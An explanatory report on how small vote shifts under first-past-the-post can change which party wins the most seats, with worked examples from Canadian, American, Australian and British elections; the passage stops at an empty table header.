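# How Easily Small Shifts in Votes Change the Largest Party under First-Past-the-Post

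## Votes, districts and the largest party

First-past-the-post is a method of electing a parliament one district at a time. Officials divide the country into districts (constituencies in Britain, ridings in Canada), and each voter marks one candidate. The candidate with the most votes in a district (a plurality) becomes its member, even with less than half the votes. Britain and Canada elect their Houses of Commons this way, India uses the method for its lower house, and most American states use it for most elections.

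The party that wins the most districts usually leads the government, so it matters how small a change in the votes would have put another party first. "Small" can mean several things. Two thousand ballots are very few in an electorate of thirty million. They would probably change nothing if they were spread evenly over the country, but they may decide who governs if they fall in a handful of close districts.

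### From one district to a parliament

Within a single district the rule is simple. Suppose three candidates get 41, 39 and 20 votes. The first one wins, although 59 voters out of 100 chose somebody else. (Whom those 59 would have taken as a second choice is unknown, since the ballot has no place for it.)

A parliament consists of the district winners. Votes do not carry over from one district to the next. A party gets one seat whether it wins a district by one vote or ten thousand, and it gets nothing for a close second place. The national vote total has no formal role, so two parties with the same total can win very different numbers of seats.

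In Quebec's provincial election of October 2026, Coalition Avenir Québec, which had governed the province for eight years, took about 13% of the vote and won no seats, while Québec solidaire took about 12% and won nine, according to MTL Blog's *Five takeaways from Quebec election as Parti Québécois forms minority government* (2026). The Coalition won no seats because it did not come first in any district.

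A party can win a majority of the seats with far less than half of the votes. In a two-party election with seven districts of 100 voters each, a party that wins four districts by 51 to 49 and gets no votes in the other three has a majority of the seats with 204 of the 700 votes, or 29%. With more districts, the share needed falls towards a quarter. With a third party, 34 votes in each of four districts can be enough, which is 19% of the total. No real election is this extreme, but parties commonly win most of the seats without most of the votes. In Canada, a party has won a majority of both only six times since 1900, most recently in 1984.

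### An example with seven districts

A small invented election illustrates most of the important points. It has seven districts, D1 to D7, with 100 voters each, and three parties, A, B and C.

| District | A | B | C | Finishing order | District margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 52 | 40 | 8 | A, B, C | 12 |
| D2 | 46 | 44 | 10 | A, B, C | 2 |
| D3 | 41 | 39 | 20 | A, B, C | 2 |
| D4 | 38 | 30 | 32 | A, C, B | 6 |
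| D5 | 30 | 60 | 10 | B, A, C | 30 |
| D6 | 35 | 55 | 10 | B, A, C | 20 |
| D7 | 12 | 43 | 45 | C, B, A | 2 |
| All votes | 254 | 311 | 135 | | |
| Seats | 4 | 2 | 1 | | |

The last column gives the district margin, which is the winner's votes minus the runner-up's. Because every district here has 100 voters, a margin of 2 votes is also a margin of 2 percentage points. In real districts the two numbers differ, so one has to say whether a margin is in votes or percentage points.

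The margin in D4 is 6 votes, measured between A and the runner-up, C. B, A's main rival in the parliament, finished third, 8 votes behind A. A would lose a seat if either party won D4, but B would catch up faster by winning it itself.

### Most votes, most seats, a majority of seats

A party can "win" an election in three senses, and the same party need not win in all three.

Who has the most votes? B does, with 311 of 700, or 44%.

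A has the most seats, with four. In this report, the largest party is the one that wins the most districts, whether or not it has a majority of seats or the most votes. Its seat lead is the number of districts it won minus the number won by the second-largest party. A's lead is therefore four minus two, or two, and C's single seat doesn't affect it.

Does anyone have a majority of the seats? The majority threshold is the smallest number of seats that is more than half of the parliament. For seven seats it is four, and A reaches it with nothing to spare. (The British government's own guide to its rules and conventions, the Cabinet Office's *The Cabinet Manual* (2011), puts the same condition another way: the largest party must have more seats than all the other parties combined.)

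Party A can lose its majority and still be the largest party. If C had won D4, A would have three seats, one short of a majority, and B and C would have two each. A party with more than half the seats, however, is always the largest.

An election is an inversion when the party with the most seats is not the party with the most votes. The example is a fairly severe inversion, since B has 57 more votes than A but half as many seats. B's votes are distributed inefficiently across the districts. It won D5 with 60 votes and D6 with 55, where 31 and 36 would have been enough against the same opponents, and it lost D2, D3 and D7 by two votes each. Of B's 311 votes, 196 went to candidates who lost. A's four winning candidates received 177 votes in total. Real elections have also produced inversions, including Canada's in 2019 and 2021 and Britain's in February 1974.

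In the Quebec result, the Parti Québécois had the most votes, at about 28%, and the most seats, with 60 of 127 against 39 for the Liberals. So there was no inversion, and its 21-seat lead was comfortable, but it fell short of the 64 seats needed for a majority.

### What first place is worth

How much it matters to be the largest party depends mostly on whether that party also has a majority.

The formal test for a British government is whether it has the confidence of the House of Commons. The King appoints as Prime Minister the person best able to command that confidence, a rule that Torrance (2026), in *Constitutional conventions*, lists among those that bind politicians in practice although courts do not enforce them. A government shows that it has the Commons' confidence by winning the votes that could bring it down. A party with a majority of the seats can do this with its own members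 alone. If that party is already in office, it stays there. Otherwise, the old government resigns at once and the majority party's leader becomes Prime Minister.

Winning the most seats without a majority does not give a party the right to govern. Being the largest party is then significant "politically and arithmetically, but not constitutionally", according to *Westminster in an age of minorities* (2015), a report by the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Any party may negotiate with any other. According to the Cabinet Office's manual, the sitting Prime Minister may stay on to wait for the new House of Commons to meet, but should resign once it is clear that the House will not support the government and that there is an obvious alternative. The government is now rewriting the manual, but a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that this convention stands, according to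 Hansard (2026), the official record of debates.

The largest party still has a real advantage in forming a government, because it needs the fewest extra votes to reach a majority. In Quebec the Parti Québécois needed four more votes in the assembly, and Québec solidaire, which also wants independence for the province, had nine. The Liberals would have needed 25. In the UK, the largest party led the government after the 2010 and 2017 elections, although neither gave any party a majority. According to UK Parliament's *Hung parliament*, the Conservatives formed a coalition with the Liberal Democrats in 2010 and governed as a minority with the help of the Democratic Unionist Party in 2017. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) studies the party with the most seats because that party typically takes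 the lead in forming a government.

The largest party typically forms the government, but not always. After Israel's 2009 election, the largest party, Kadima, could not put together a coalition, and the second-largest, Likud, formed the government. Israel uses proportional representation, which normally produces parliaments without a majority, but the British rules would also allow the second-largest party to govern. When two parties are nearly level and neither is close to a majority, which of them governs may depend more on the smaller parties than on the few seats between them.

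### Ties

Small changes often produce ties, so the treatment of ties affects the answers.

A district's seat changes hands only if the challenger is strictly ahead. In D2, A leads B by 46 votes to 44. If one of A's voters had chosen B, the count would be 45 to 45 and A would keep the seat. Real elections break ties in their own ways (in Britain, the returning officer draws lots), but with a fixed rule the calculation doesn't depend on chance.

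In the parliament, a tie for the most seats counts as the leader losing its lead. If D2 passed to B, A and B would have three seats each and C would have one. No party would be the largest, so A would have lost its lead even though B had not overtaken it.

How to treat ties is partly a matter of taste. Boehmer and colleagues count every party that ties for the most seats as a winner, so they would still count A as winning if the parties tied at three seats each. This makes a leading party look somewhat safer than the stricter convention does. The difference should be slight in a parliament of 650 seats, but it may well be larger in a small council. Of the 1,317 Polish local councils in their data, which have between 15 and 23 seats each, 124 finished with a tie for first place.

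### Four kinds of small shift

Recorded votes are only an approximate picture of what an electorate wants. Voters decide in a hurry, or cannot get to the polls, or change their minds a month later, and counting staff and machines make mistakes. Each of these is a reason to wonder whether a slightly different set of votes would have produced a different largest party. There are at least four ways of making "slightly different" precise:

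- Somebody who can see all the results changes a few chosen ballots, wherever they do the most damage, and the ballot margin is the fewest that will cost the largest party its sole lead.
- An even swing, or uniform swing, moves the same number of percentage points from one party to another in every district, roughly as a national change of mood would.
- Random ballot errors, or ballot noise, alter individual ballots independently of one another, with nobody choosing which.
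- Random changes of finishing order, or finishing-order noise, swap parties that finished next to each other in a district, whatever the number of votes between them.

These measure different things, so they can give different results for which districts are close and whether an election was close at all.

Finishing-order noise depends on the order in which the parties finish, not on the vote margins between them. It therefore puts A nearer to winning D5 than B is to winning D4, because A finished second in D5 and has to pass only one party, while B finished third in D4 and has to pass two. In votes, B came much nearer to winning, at 8 votes behind the winner in D4 compared with A's 30 in D5.

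District size also matters. If every number in the table is multiplied by a thousand, A wins D2 by 46,000 to 44,000. The percentages and finishing orders stay the same, so an even swing that would have unseated A before still does, and noise in the finishing orders has exactly the same effect as in the small election. But changing the result with chosen ballots now takes far more of them. Random errors are also much less likely to change the result, because in a large count they mostly cancel out, and the remainder is small next to a lead of 2,000. A slight change in public opinion could therefore change the outcome of an election like this even though careless counting would be very unlikely to.

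The ballot margin measures the worst case, which can differ from the usual case. It depends on the fewest vote changes that would produce a different result, and it is the same whether there is one way to do this or fifty. Boehmer and colleagues illustrate the point with a pair of elections that is easily adapted to districts. In the district version, two parliaments each have 99 seats and many parties, and in both, party *a* wins 50 seats and party *b* wins 49. In the first parliament, *b* is the runner-up in all 50 of *a*'s districts, and *a* comes last in all 49 of *b*'s. In the second, *b* comes last in all of *a*'s districts, and *a* is the runner-up in all of *b*'s.

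Party *a* leads *b* by one seat in both parliaments, so a single district going from *a* to *b* would reverse the lead in either. Random changes of finishing order affect the two parliaments very differently. Where *b* is the runner-up in all of *a*'s 50 districts, swapping the top two parties in any one of them puts *b* in front, and there is no district where a single swap would gain *a* a seat. Where *b* comes last in *a*'s districts, a swap that takes a seat from *a* gives it to a third party, and swapping the top two parties in any of *b*'s 49 districts gives *a* another seat.

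## The fewest ballots that would change the largest party

The ballot margin is a worst case, the fewest well-chosen ballots that would end the largest party's sole lead in seats. To calculate it, one first works out how many ballots would change the winner of each district, and then finds the set of districts that would remove the lead with the fewest ballots in total.

### The cost of one district

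Suppose the winner of a district leads the runner-up by *m* votes. When a voter switches from the winner to the runner-up, the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the gap shrinks by two. After *k* switches it is *m* − 2*k*, and the runner-up is strictly ahead once 2*k* is greater than *m*. The smallest number that will do is

floor(*m*/2) + 1,

where "floor" means rounding down. A margin of 2 votes takes two switches, and a margin of 1 takes one.

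Each new voter for the runner-up closes the gap by only one vote, so overtaking the winner takes *m* + 1 of them. The result also changes if *m* + 1 of the winner's supporters stay at home.

The two counts differ by a factor of nearly two, so a figure for how close an election was means little unless it is clear which kind of change it counts. In the 2024 US House of Representatives election, the Republicans won 220 seats and the Democrats 215, so three more seats would have given the Democrats control. Inside Elections' *The 7,309-Vote Election* takes its title from the combined margins of the three closest Republican wins, which were 799 votes in Iowa's 1st district, 2,448 in Colorado's 8th and 4,062 in Pennsylvania's 7th. That total is about 0.005% of the 147.7 million votes cast for House candidates.

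Strictly, 7,309 extra Democratic votes would only have tied the three races, and it would have taken 7,312 to win them. If Republican voters had switched instead, 400 in Iowa, 1,225 in Colorado and 2,032 in Pennsylvania would have been enough, or 3,657 altogether. That is the ballot margin. (The two closest races in the country, both in California, had margins of 187 and 653 votes, but they don't enter into it because the Democrats had already won them.)

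A party that finished third has two opponents to pass. *How to Tamper with a Parliament* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple rule for this case, which is to move votes one at a time from the currently strongest party to the intended winner until the intended winner leads. In D3 of the seven-district example, A has 41 votes, B has 39 and C has 20. The first two votes come from A, leaving A and B tied at 39. The next twelve come alternately from A and B. After these 14 changes, C wins with 34 votes to 33 each for A and B.

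### From districts to the seat lead

A direct flip, in which a district passes from the largest party to its main rival, cuts the seat lead by two, because one party loses a seat and the other gains it. The lead shrinks by only one if the largest party loses a district to a third party, or if the rival takes a district from a third party. Changing votes in districts the rival already holds cannot reduce the lead, however close those races were.

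With only two parties, every useful change moves a seat from the largest party to the other. To find the minimum, it is enough to rank the largest party's districts by the number of ballots needed to flip each one, then flip those that need the fewest until the lead is gone. A lead of *L* seats requires *L*/2 flips, rounded up. In the House, where the lead was five seats, that means three flips.

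With more than two parties, let *L* be the largest party's lead in seats over one rival. Each district offers up to two useful changes. A direct flip from the largest party to the rival takes *t* ballots and cuts the lead by two, and the smallest change that cuts the lead by one takes *s* ballots. The task is to choose at most one change per district so that the cuts add up to at least *L*, using the fewest ballots. The ballot margin is the lowest total found across all rivals. If the rival has to pull ahead, not just draw level, the cuts must add up to at least *L* + 1.

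The standard way to solve such a problem is dynamic programming, which builds the answer up one district at a time. Let *F*(*i*, *r*) be the fewest ballots that cut the lead by at least *r* seats using only the first *i* districts. Then *F*(*i*, *r*) is the smallest of

- *F*(*i* − 1, *r*), which leaves district *i* alone,
- *s* + *F*(*i* − 1, *r* − 1), which makes a change there that cuts the lead by one, and
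- *t* + *F*(*i* − 1, *r* − 2), which flips it directly.

Here *s* and *t* are the numbers of ballots needed in district *i*. With no districts, the number needed is zero if *r* is zero or less and infinite otherwise. The answer is the table entry for the last district and *r* = *L*. For 343 seats and a lead of 25, the table has about 9,000 entries, which a computer can easily calculate.

The seven-district example is small enough to do by eye. These are the prices when B is the rival:

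| District | Won by | Ballots for B to win it | Cut in A's lead over B | Ballots for C to win it | Cut in A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | A | 7 | 2 | 26 | 1 |
| D2 | A | 2 | 2 | 24 | 1 |
| D3 | A | 2 | 2 | 14 | 1 |
| D4 | A | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| D7 | C | 2 | 1 | – | – |

A leads B by two seats. Flipping either D2 or D3 takes two ballots and leaves A and B tied at three seats each. One ballot cannot change the winner of any district, so the ballot margin is 2.

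For B to pull ahead, A's lead over it has to shrink by at least three seats. Flipping both D2 and D3 takes four ballots and gives B four seats to A's two. Flipping D2 and taking D7 from C also takes four ballots, and B then leads A by four seats to three. C is much less of a threat because it starts three seats behind A. Drawing level with A would take at least six ballots, four for C to win D4 and two for B to take D2 or D3 from A.

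Removing a party from first place is an easier problem than putting a chosen party there. To remove A, only one other party has to catch up, so the calculation can compare two parties' seats at a time. Putting B first also requires keeping every other party below B, and a seat taken from A may help C too much. Bredereck and colleagues prove that the first problem can be solved quickly under first-past-the-post, even with many districts and parties. The second is NP-hard, so no known method is sure to stay fast as the election grows. This should rarely matter in practice, since few parliaments have more than two or three parties with a chance of coming first.

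### Two distances in Canada's 2025 election

How close an election was depends on which result one wants to change. In Canada's April 2025 election, the Liberals won 169 of the 343 seats, three short of the 172 needed for a majority. The Conservatives won 144, the Bloc Québécois 22, the New Democratic Party (NDP) seven and the Greens one.

According to The Hill Times' *Carney Liberals missed winning majority by only 60 votes* (2025), 60 more Liberal votes in three districts would have produced a majority, in an election with 19.5 million votes. Elections Canada's *Official Voting Results* (2025) lists the Liberals' losing margins as 4 votes in Windsor—Tecumseh—Lakeshore, 12 in Terra Nova—The Peninsulas and 41 in Nunavut. Winning each seat would have taken one more vote than the margin, so the Liberals needed 5, 13 and 42 additional votes, a total of 60. If supporters of the winning candidates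 had switched to the Liberals instead, 3, 7 and 21 switches would have been enough, a total of 31.

Their first place was much safer. The Liberals led the Conservatives by 25 seats. Twelve direct flips would have cut that to one, so at least 13 districts had to change hands before the Liberals lost their sole lead. The cheapest 13 were these:

| District | Runner-up | Margin in votes | Ballots to switch |
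|---|---|---|---|
| Terrebonne | Bloc Québécois | 1 | 1 |
| Milton East—Halton Hills South | Conservative | 21 | 11 |
| Kitchener—Conestoga | Conservative | 522 | 262 |
| Brampton Centre | Conservative | 611 | 306 |
| Brampton North—Caledon | Conservative | 742 | 372 |
| Brampton South | Conservative | 808 | 405 |
| Eglinton—Lawrence | Conservative | 888 | 445 |
| Kelowna | Conservative | 1,082 | 542 |
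| Richmond East—Steveston | Conservative | 1,100 | 551 |
| Labrador | Conservative | 1,102 | 552 |
| Cumberland—Colchester | Conservative | 1,228 | 615 |
| Calgary Confederation | Conservative | 1,273 | 637 |
| Nipissing—Timiskaming | Conservative | 1,553 | 777 |

Flipping the twelve districts with a Conservative runner-up takes 5,475 ballots and leaves the Liberals ahead by 157 seats to 156. Flipping Sault Ste. Marie—Algoma to the Conservatives as well would take another 865 ballots, but flipping Terrebonne to the Bloc takes only one, because the Liberals won it by a single vote after a recount. The ballot margin is therefore 5,476, which produces a tie at 156 seats each.

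To put the Conservatives ahead, the Liberals would have to lose one more seat. The seat requiring the fewest switched ballots was Longueuil—Saint-Hubert, which the Bloc could have won with 385. That brings the total to 5,861 and gives the Conservatives a lead of 156 seats to 155. Flipping thirteen seats directly from the Liberals to the Conservatives would have had a similar effect but required 6,340 switched ballots. The plan requiring the fewest ballots therefore includes two Bloc victories.

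Removing the Liberals from first place would have taken about 177 times as many ballots as giving them a majority. Even so, 5,476 ballots is only 0.028% of the votes, or about one in 3,600. The Liberals led the national vote by 2.4 percentage points, or roughly 470,000 votes. If new voters had changed the results in the same 13 districts instead, it would have taken 10,944 of them.

### When voters rank the candidates

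The same approach works for other parliaments with single-member districts, though the district step can be much harder. In Australia, for example, voters rank the candidates for their district. Officials count the first preferences, eliminate the candidate with the fewest, and transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice who is still in the race. They repeat this until one candidate remains.

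*Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2017) applies the idea to the 2015 election for the 93-seat Legislative Assembly of New South Wales. The Coalition of the Liberal and National parties won 54 seats, and Labor (including its rural branch, Country Labor) won 34. The Coalition received 46% of first preferences, Labor 34% and the Greens 10%.

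People usually judge how close a district is in such a system by its last round, when two candidates remain. The last-round margin is half the difference between their votes, rounded up. It can be far more than the number of ballots needed to change the winner, because a small change in an early round may eliminate a different candidate and transfer many ballots elsewhere.

The paper has an example with 136 voters and three candidates. Candidate *a* has 55 first preferences, *b* has 41 and *c* has 40. All of *b*'s voters put *c* second. Of *c*'s voters, 25 put *a* second and the other 15 ranked nobody else. Candidate *c* is eliminated first, and *a* beats *b* by 80 to 41. The last-round margin is 20, which is half the difference between their votes, rounded up. The true margin is one ballot, because if one of *b*'s voters had put *c* first, *b* would have been eliminated with 40 votes, all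 of which would have gone to *c*, and *c* would have beaten *a* by 81 to 55.

Half a dozen candidates can be eliminated in hundreds of different orders, and checking every order for every district would be slow. Blom and colleagues use a search that builds the orders backwards. It starts from each possible alternative winner, adds a candidate who might have been eliminated last, then one eliminated before that, and so on. For each partial order, the program calculates a minimum number of ballot changes that any completion of it would need. If that minimum is no lower than the best solution found so far, the program skips every completion of that partial order. For a complete order, a linear program (a standard method for finding the smallest value that satisfies a set of constraints) gives the number of changes.

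The last-round margin was correct in 88 of the 93 districts. In four of the other five, the error was modest. The correct margin in Maitland, for example, was 4,012 rather than 5,446, and in Heffron it was 5,824 rather than 5,835. The exception was Lismore, where the Nationals' last-round margin was 1,173 but changing only 209 ballots would have elected the Labor candidate.

Once the program has a true margin for every district, the parliamentary step is simple. The majority threshold was 47, so the Coalition had to lose eight seats to fall below it. Its eight cheapest seats were these:

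| District | Ballots to change |
|---|---|
| East Hills | 189 |
| Lismore | 209 |
| Upper Hunter | 866 |
| Monaro | 1,122 |
| Coogee | 1,243 |
| Tweed | 1,291 |
| Penrith | 2,576 |
| Holsworthy | 2,902 |

The total is 10,398, or about 0.23% of the 4.56 million votes. Anyone who relied on the last-round margins would have arrived at 11,362, and the whole difference comes from Lismore. (These figures let a tie count in the challenger's favour, which is slightly more generous than requiring the challenger to be strictly ahead. In a total of this size it makes almost no difference.)

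Labor needed 13 more seats to win a majority by itself, which would have required at least 22,746 ballots to change, or about 0.5% of the votes. Ten of those seats would have come from the Coalition and three from the Greens. For Labor and the Greens to reach a majority together, at least 16,349 ballots would have had to change.

When a particular party has to gain a seat, the calculation must use the number of changed ballots that would elect that party, which can be higher than the number that would defeat the sitting winner. In the district of Sydney, 2,864 changed ballots would have elected an independent, but electing Labor would have taken 5,583. Using the lower figure would have wrongly counted Sydney among the seats Labor could gain with the fewest changed ballots.

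The study is about control of the government, but its district figures also show how many ballots would have had to change for the Coalition to lose first place, if one treats the Coalition as a single party. It led Labor by 20 seats, so ten direct flips would have produced a tie at 44 seats each. The ten flips needing the fewest ballots require 16,349 in total. The tenth, in Oatley, requires 3,006 and cuts the lead by two. Labor could get the same cut with fewer ballots by instead taking two seats from the Greens, Ballina with 1,130 and Balmain with 1,731. The total falls to 16,204, with a tie at 45 seats each. Dynamic programming finds this combination, but sorting the Coalition's seats by the number of ballots required would miss it.

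So the Coalition would have lost its majority well before it lost first place. Canada's Liberals did not have a majority, and the 31 ballots would have given them one.

### The problem of hindsight

An obvious objection to these numbers is that nobody knows which ballots would most easily change the result until the count is over, so no party can target them. The three districts that kept the Liberals from a majority are in the Arctic, Newfoundland and southern Ontario, and had little in common. Greg Lyle, who runs a Canadian polling firm, told The Hill Times that it would have been very difficult for the party to target them. The Conservatives had led the polls by a wide margin for about 18 months before the race turned around early in 2025, and it takes weeks to organise an effort to get supporters to the polls. Stephen Carter, a political strategist, said that a campaign can always find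 another 20 to 40 supporters. That would have been enough in Windsor or Terra Nova, but presumably the Conservatives could have found as many.

American parties do somewhat better at predicting where the close races will be. According to Inside Elections, all of the closest House races of 2024 were already among those considered most competitive, and outside groups spent $234 million on the ten closest. In 2022, however, the national Democrats made no serious effort in two of the five closest races. Even a campaign that knows the right districts cannot control exactly how many voters switch, such as 400 Republicans in Iowa, or stop its opponents from responding.

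Even somebody with full information would have to calculate carefully. Bredereck and colleagues tested simple strategies for moving votes on data from real elections, mainly under proportional methods of sharing out seats. These strategies often needed 1.2 to 3 times as many votes as the best one, and sometimes more than 6.5 times as many.

A more serious problem with the ballot margin is that real changes in opinion cross district boundaries. Whatever might have moved 262 voters from the Liberals to the Conservatives in Kitchener—Conestoga would probably have moved some in the next district too, where they would not have changed the result. This is one reason why analysts more often work with a uniform swing. The ballot margin also ignores every change in the other direction. A rerun of the election may have had a good chance of producing a Liberal majority, but showing that would take a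 different calculation from the one that produced the figure of 31.

The ballot margin is still useful because if fewer ballots than that were wrong, the reported largest party is correct, whatever caused the errors and wherever they happened. This also holds for ballots that officials lost or wrongly accepted, since a missing or extra ballot changes the gap between two candidates by only one vote, compared with two for a switched ballot.

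This makes it a quick test after something has gone wrong. Blom and colleagues suggest using it to check whether a known fault was large enough to change the outcome, or whether votes that arrived through an insecure channel could have decided the result. They also want to use it to plan audits, which check the count against a sample of the paper ballots. Bredereck and colleagues similarly suggest that a small enough distance may be a good reason to ask for an audit.

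If there are fewer doubtful ballots than the margin, the result stands. If there are more, the result may still be right, but checking it requires finding out where those ballots were cast. In Canada, 5,475 misread ballots could not have moved the Liberals out of first place, however they were distributed. As few as 31 could have hidden a Liberal majority, but only if they fell in three particular districts and every error went against the Liberals.

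## Close districts and even shifts across the country

The ballot margin concentrates all vote changes in a few districts, while a uniform swing moves the same number of percentage points from one party to another in every district.

A swing of *t* points takes *t* from one party and gives *t* to the other, so the gap between them closes by 2*t*. A party 6 points behind therefore needs a swing of just over 3. In the seven-district example, a growing swing from A to B has these effects:

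| Swing from A to B | A | B | C | Districts B has just gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 point | 4 | 2 | 1 | |
| Over 1, up to 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | D2 and D3, from A |
| Over 2, up to 4 | 2 | 5 | 0 | D7, from C |
| Over 4, up to 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 | D4, from A |
| Over 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 | D1, from A |

A swing of just over one point is enough to make B the largest party. With 100 voters per district, that means two voters switching in each, or 14 altogether, although the ballot margin is only 2. Ten of the 14 live in districts where they change nothing. A swing from B to A has no effect until it passes 10 points and A takes D6.

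If only two parties matter, let A lead B by *L* seats, and let *D*(*t*) be the number of A's districts where B came second by a margin of less than 2*t*. A swing of *t* from A to B flips each of these districts directly, so the lead falls to *L* − 2*D*(*t*). A loses its sole lead when *D*(*t*) is at least *L*/2, and B moves ahead when it is more than *L*/2. As with the ballot margin, the result depends on the *L*/2 closest districts (rounding up) that A holds against B. To end A's sole lead, the swing must exceed half the margin in the least close of these.

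B also takes a district from a third party, C, if it was less than *t* points behind, and A may lose one to C if it was less than *t* points ahead. The limit is *t* because C's vote does not change. Each of these changes cuts A's lead by one seat, so A loses its sole lead when twice the number of direct flips, plus the seats it loses to third parties, plus the seats B takes from them, is at least *L*.

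### Seats per point

A seats-votes curve plots a party's seats against its national vote as the swing varies. *Implementing partisan symmetry* (DeFord, Dhamankar and colleagues, 2020) includes one for two parties and five districts, in which the first party has 21%, 51%, 61%, 85% and 87% of the vote. That party averages 61% and wins four seats. The curve has a step wherever a district crosses 50%. If the party's average falls just below 60%, it loses the district where it had 51%, but the average can then fall to 50% before it loses another.

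With hundreds of districts, a party's seats rise almost smoothly with its national vote. The slope of that rise is the party's responsiveness, or the change in its seats for a one-point change in its vote. With two parties, an even one-point swing to a party wins it every district where it had between 49% and 50%, so its responsiveness is the number of districts it lost by less than two points, regardless of how many districts are safe.

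If the margin between two parties in a district is under 5 points, each has between 47.5% and 52.5%, a band five points wide. If *K* districts are spread fairly evenly across that band, each point of swing changes the winner in about *K*/5 of them.

In *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition*, Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023) measured how much district lines affect the relationship between votes and seats in the US House of Representatives. In most American states, politicians draw the lines, often to help their own party. For each state with more than one district, the researchers compared the 2022 map with 5,000 computer-drawn plans that followed the state's legal rules but ignored party advantage. They estimated each district's leaning from the 2016 and 2020 presidential votes, then used a model fitted to House elections since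 1976 to calculate how many seats each party would win at different levels of the national vote.

The real map had 34 districts with vote shares between 47.5% and 52.5%, while the computer-drawn plans had 50 on average. When a party's national vote was between 45% and 55%, each extra point brought it 7.8 seats on the real map and 9.2 on the computer-drawn plans. The rough rule of dividing the number of close districts by five gives 6.8 and 10. The parties' efforts to gain seats mostly cancelled out, leaving the Republicans with about two extra, but both parties also made seats safer in the process, and that effect did not cancel out.

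Three more seats would have given the Democrats the House in 2024. At 7.8 seats per point, three seats correspond to a shift of a little under 0.4 points across the country. That is more than half a million voters changing sides, compared with the ballot margin of 3,657 voters in the right districts. This estimate is approximate because 7.8 is an average over a wide range and some states have redrawn their districts since 2022.

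### The cube rule

The cube rule, the best-known formula for converting votes into seats, first appeared in a 1909 report on British elections. It predicts that if two parties' votes are in the ratio *a* to *b*, their seats will be in the ratio *a*³ to *b*³. A party that wins the vote by 52 to 48 would get about 56% of the seats.

Near an even split, the cube rule gives a party about another 3% of the seats for each extra point of the vote. That would be 19 or 20 seats in a parliament of 650, and 13 in the US House, where Kenny and colleagues found 7.8. The rule fits a country where the party's vote shares across districts follow a bell curve centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of about 13 points, so that about 3% of districts lie within each point near the middle. First-past-the-post doesn't require districts to be spread like that, and on a map with fewer close districts, each extra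 point wins fewer seats.

The rule works much worse with several parties because it doesn't account for where their votes are. In Britain's 2024 election, Labour won 35% of the vote, the Conservatives 24%, Reform UK 15% and the Liberal Democrats 13%. The rule does quite well for the top two, predicting 3.1 times as many seats for Labour as for the Conservatives; the actual ratio was 3.4. But it also predicts 1.5 times as many seats for Reform as for the Liberal Democrats. Reform won five seats and the Liberal Democrats 72, because Reform's vote was spread thinly across the country and the Liberal Democrats' was concentrated where they could win.

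The rule has a worse defect when used to predict which party comes first, because it always gives the most seats to the party with the most votes and so can never produce an inversion. In the seven-district example, it would give B about four seats and A about two, the reverse of the real result.

### Many close seats in 2024

Commentators often treat a large number of close seats as a sign that an election could easily have gone the other way. The House of Commons Library counts 115 seats that the winner took by 5% of the vote or less in 2024, nearly one in five. The House of Commons Library had counted 67 in 2019 and 97 in 2017. By this measure 2024 looks like the most fragile of the three, but the seat leads give a very different picture:

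| Election | Seats won by 5% or less | Largest party | Second party | Seat lead | Direct flips to end the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 97 | Conservative, 317 | Labour, 262 | 55 | 28 |
| 2019 | 67 | Conservative, 365 | Labour, 202 | 163 | 82 |
| 2024 | 115 | Labour, 411 | Conservative, 121 | 290 | 145 |

In 2024, 145 seats would have had to flip directly from Labour to the Conservatives for the two parties to tie at 266 each. Even if all 115 close seats had been Labour seats with a Conservative in second place, and all had flipped, Labour would still have led by 296 to 236.

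Probably fewer than half of the close seats were ones where Labour had beaten a Conservative. Among the 20 closest, there were nine. In six more, a Conservative had beaten Labour, so a Labour win would have added to its lead. The other five included two in Northern Ireland, where neither party was in contention, and one that an independent had taken from Labour. The Conservatives, who came second, held their seats by an average margin of only 8.5%, compared with 18.9% for Labour, so their seats were more vulnerable.

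The 2017 election was much closer to having a different largest party. It would have taken 28 flips, and 97 seats were close, but some of those close seats were of limited use to Labour. Scotland had 12 of the 31 seats with margins under 1%, and the Scottish National Party (SNP) was a main contender in most of Scotland. A seat that went from the Conservatives to the SNP would have cut the Conservative lead over Labour by one, while a seat that went from the Conservatives to Labour would have cut it by two.

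Whether a small, even shift in votes changes the largest party depends on how many close districts that party holds against its main rival, compared with half its seat lead. A count of all close districts also includes the rival's own seats and contests between other parties, and it leaves out the seat lead.

Three-way contests make such counts still harder to interpret. Hannah Bunting, a political scientist, found more than 100 three-way marginals in 2024, up from 17 in 2019, according to the University of Exeter's *Small changes in turnout could substantially alter election results in the future* (2025). She also calculated the effective number of parties in each constituency, a measure in which three equal parties count as three and a tiny party adds almost nothing. The average was 3.4 in 2024, compared with 2.4 in earlier elections, and more than three-quarters of constituencies had at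 least three effective parties.

In a three-way seat, the result depends on both how many votes the winner loses and where they go. In district D4 of the example, A has 38%, C has 32% and B has 30%. If A's lost votes all go to C, C wins once A loses just over 3 points. If they all go to B, B wins once A loses just over 4. If they are split equally, C wins once A loses just over 4. Bunting also warns about turnout, which fell to 59.8%. A party can lose a close seat if enough of its supporters stay at home, even if none of them switch to a rival.

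She also found that Labour won 211 more seats than in 2019 (after adjusting for new boundaries), although its vote share rose by only 1.7 points. The Conservatives' share fell by about 20 points. The average of Labour's gain and the Conservatives' loss is a swing of nearly 11 points, so Labour gained about 19 seats per point of swing. This is close to what the cube rule implies, perhaps by luck. Counting only Labour's gain in votes would give an absurd 124 seats per point, so a party's change in votes can be a poor guide to its change in seats if one ignores who lost the votes.

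### What a few points would do in 2026

The next British election would probably be far more sensitive to a small swing than the last one. Several polling firms publish estimates for every constituency using multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP). They survey several thousand people, estimate how each kind of person would vote, and combine those estimates according to who lives in each constituency.

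More in Common (2026), a research group that does its own polling, made one such projection in July and another in September. Andy Burnham became Labour prime minister between the two. The forecasting firm Electoral Calculus published *MRP Poll September 2026* (2026) and *MRP Poll October 2026* (2026), with fieldwork about three weeks apart.

| Projection | Labour vote | Labour seats | Reform vote | Reform seats | Conservative seats |
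|---|---|---|---|---|---|
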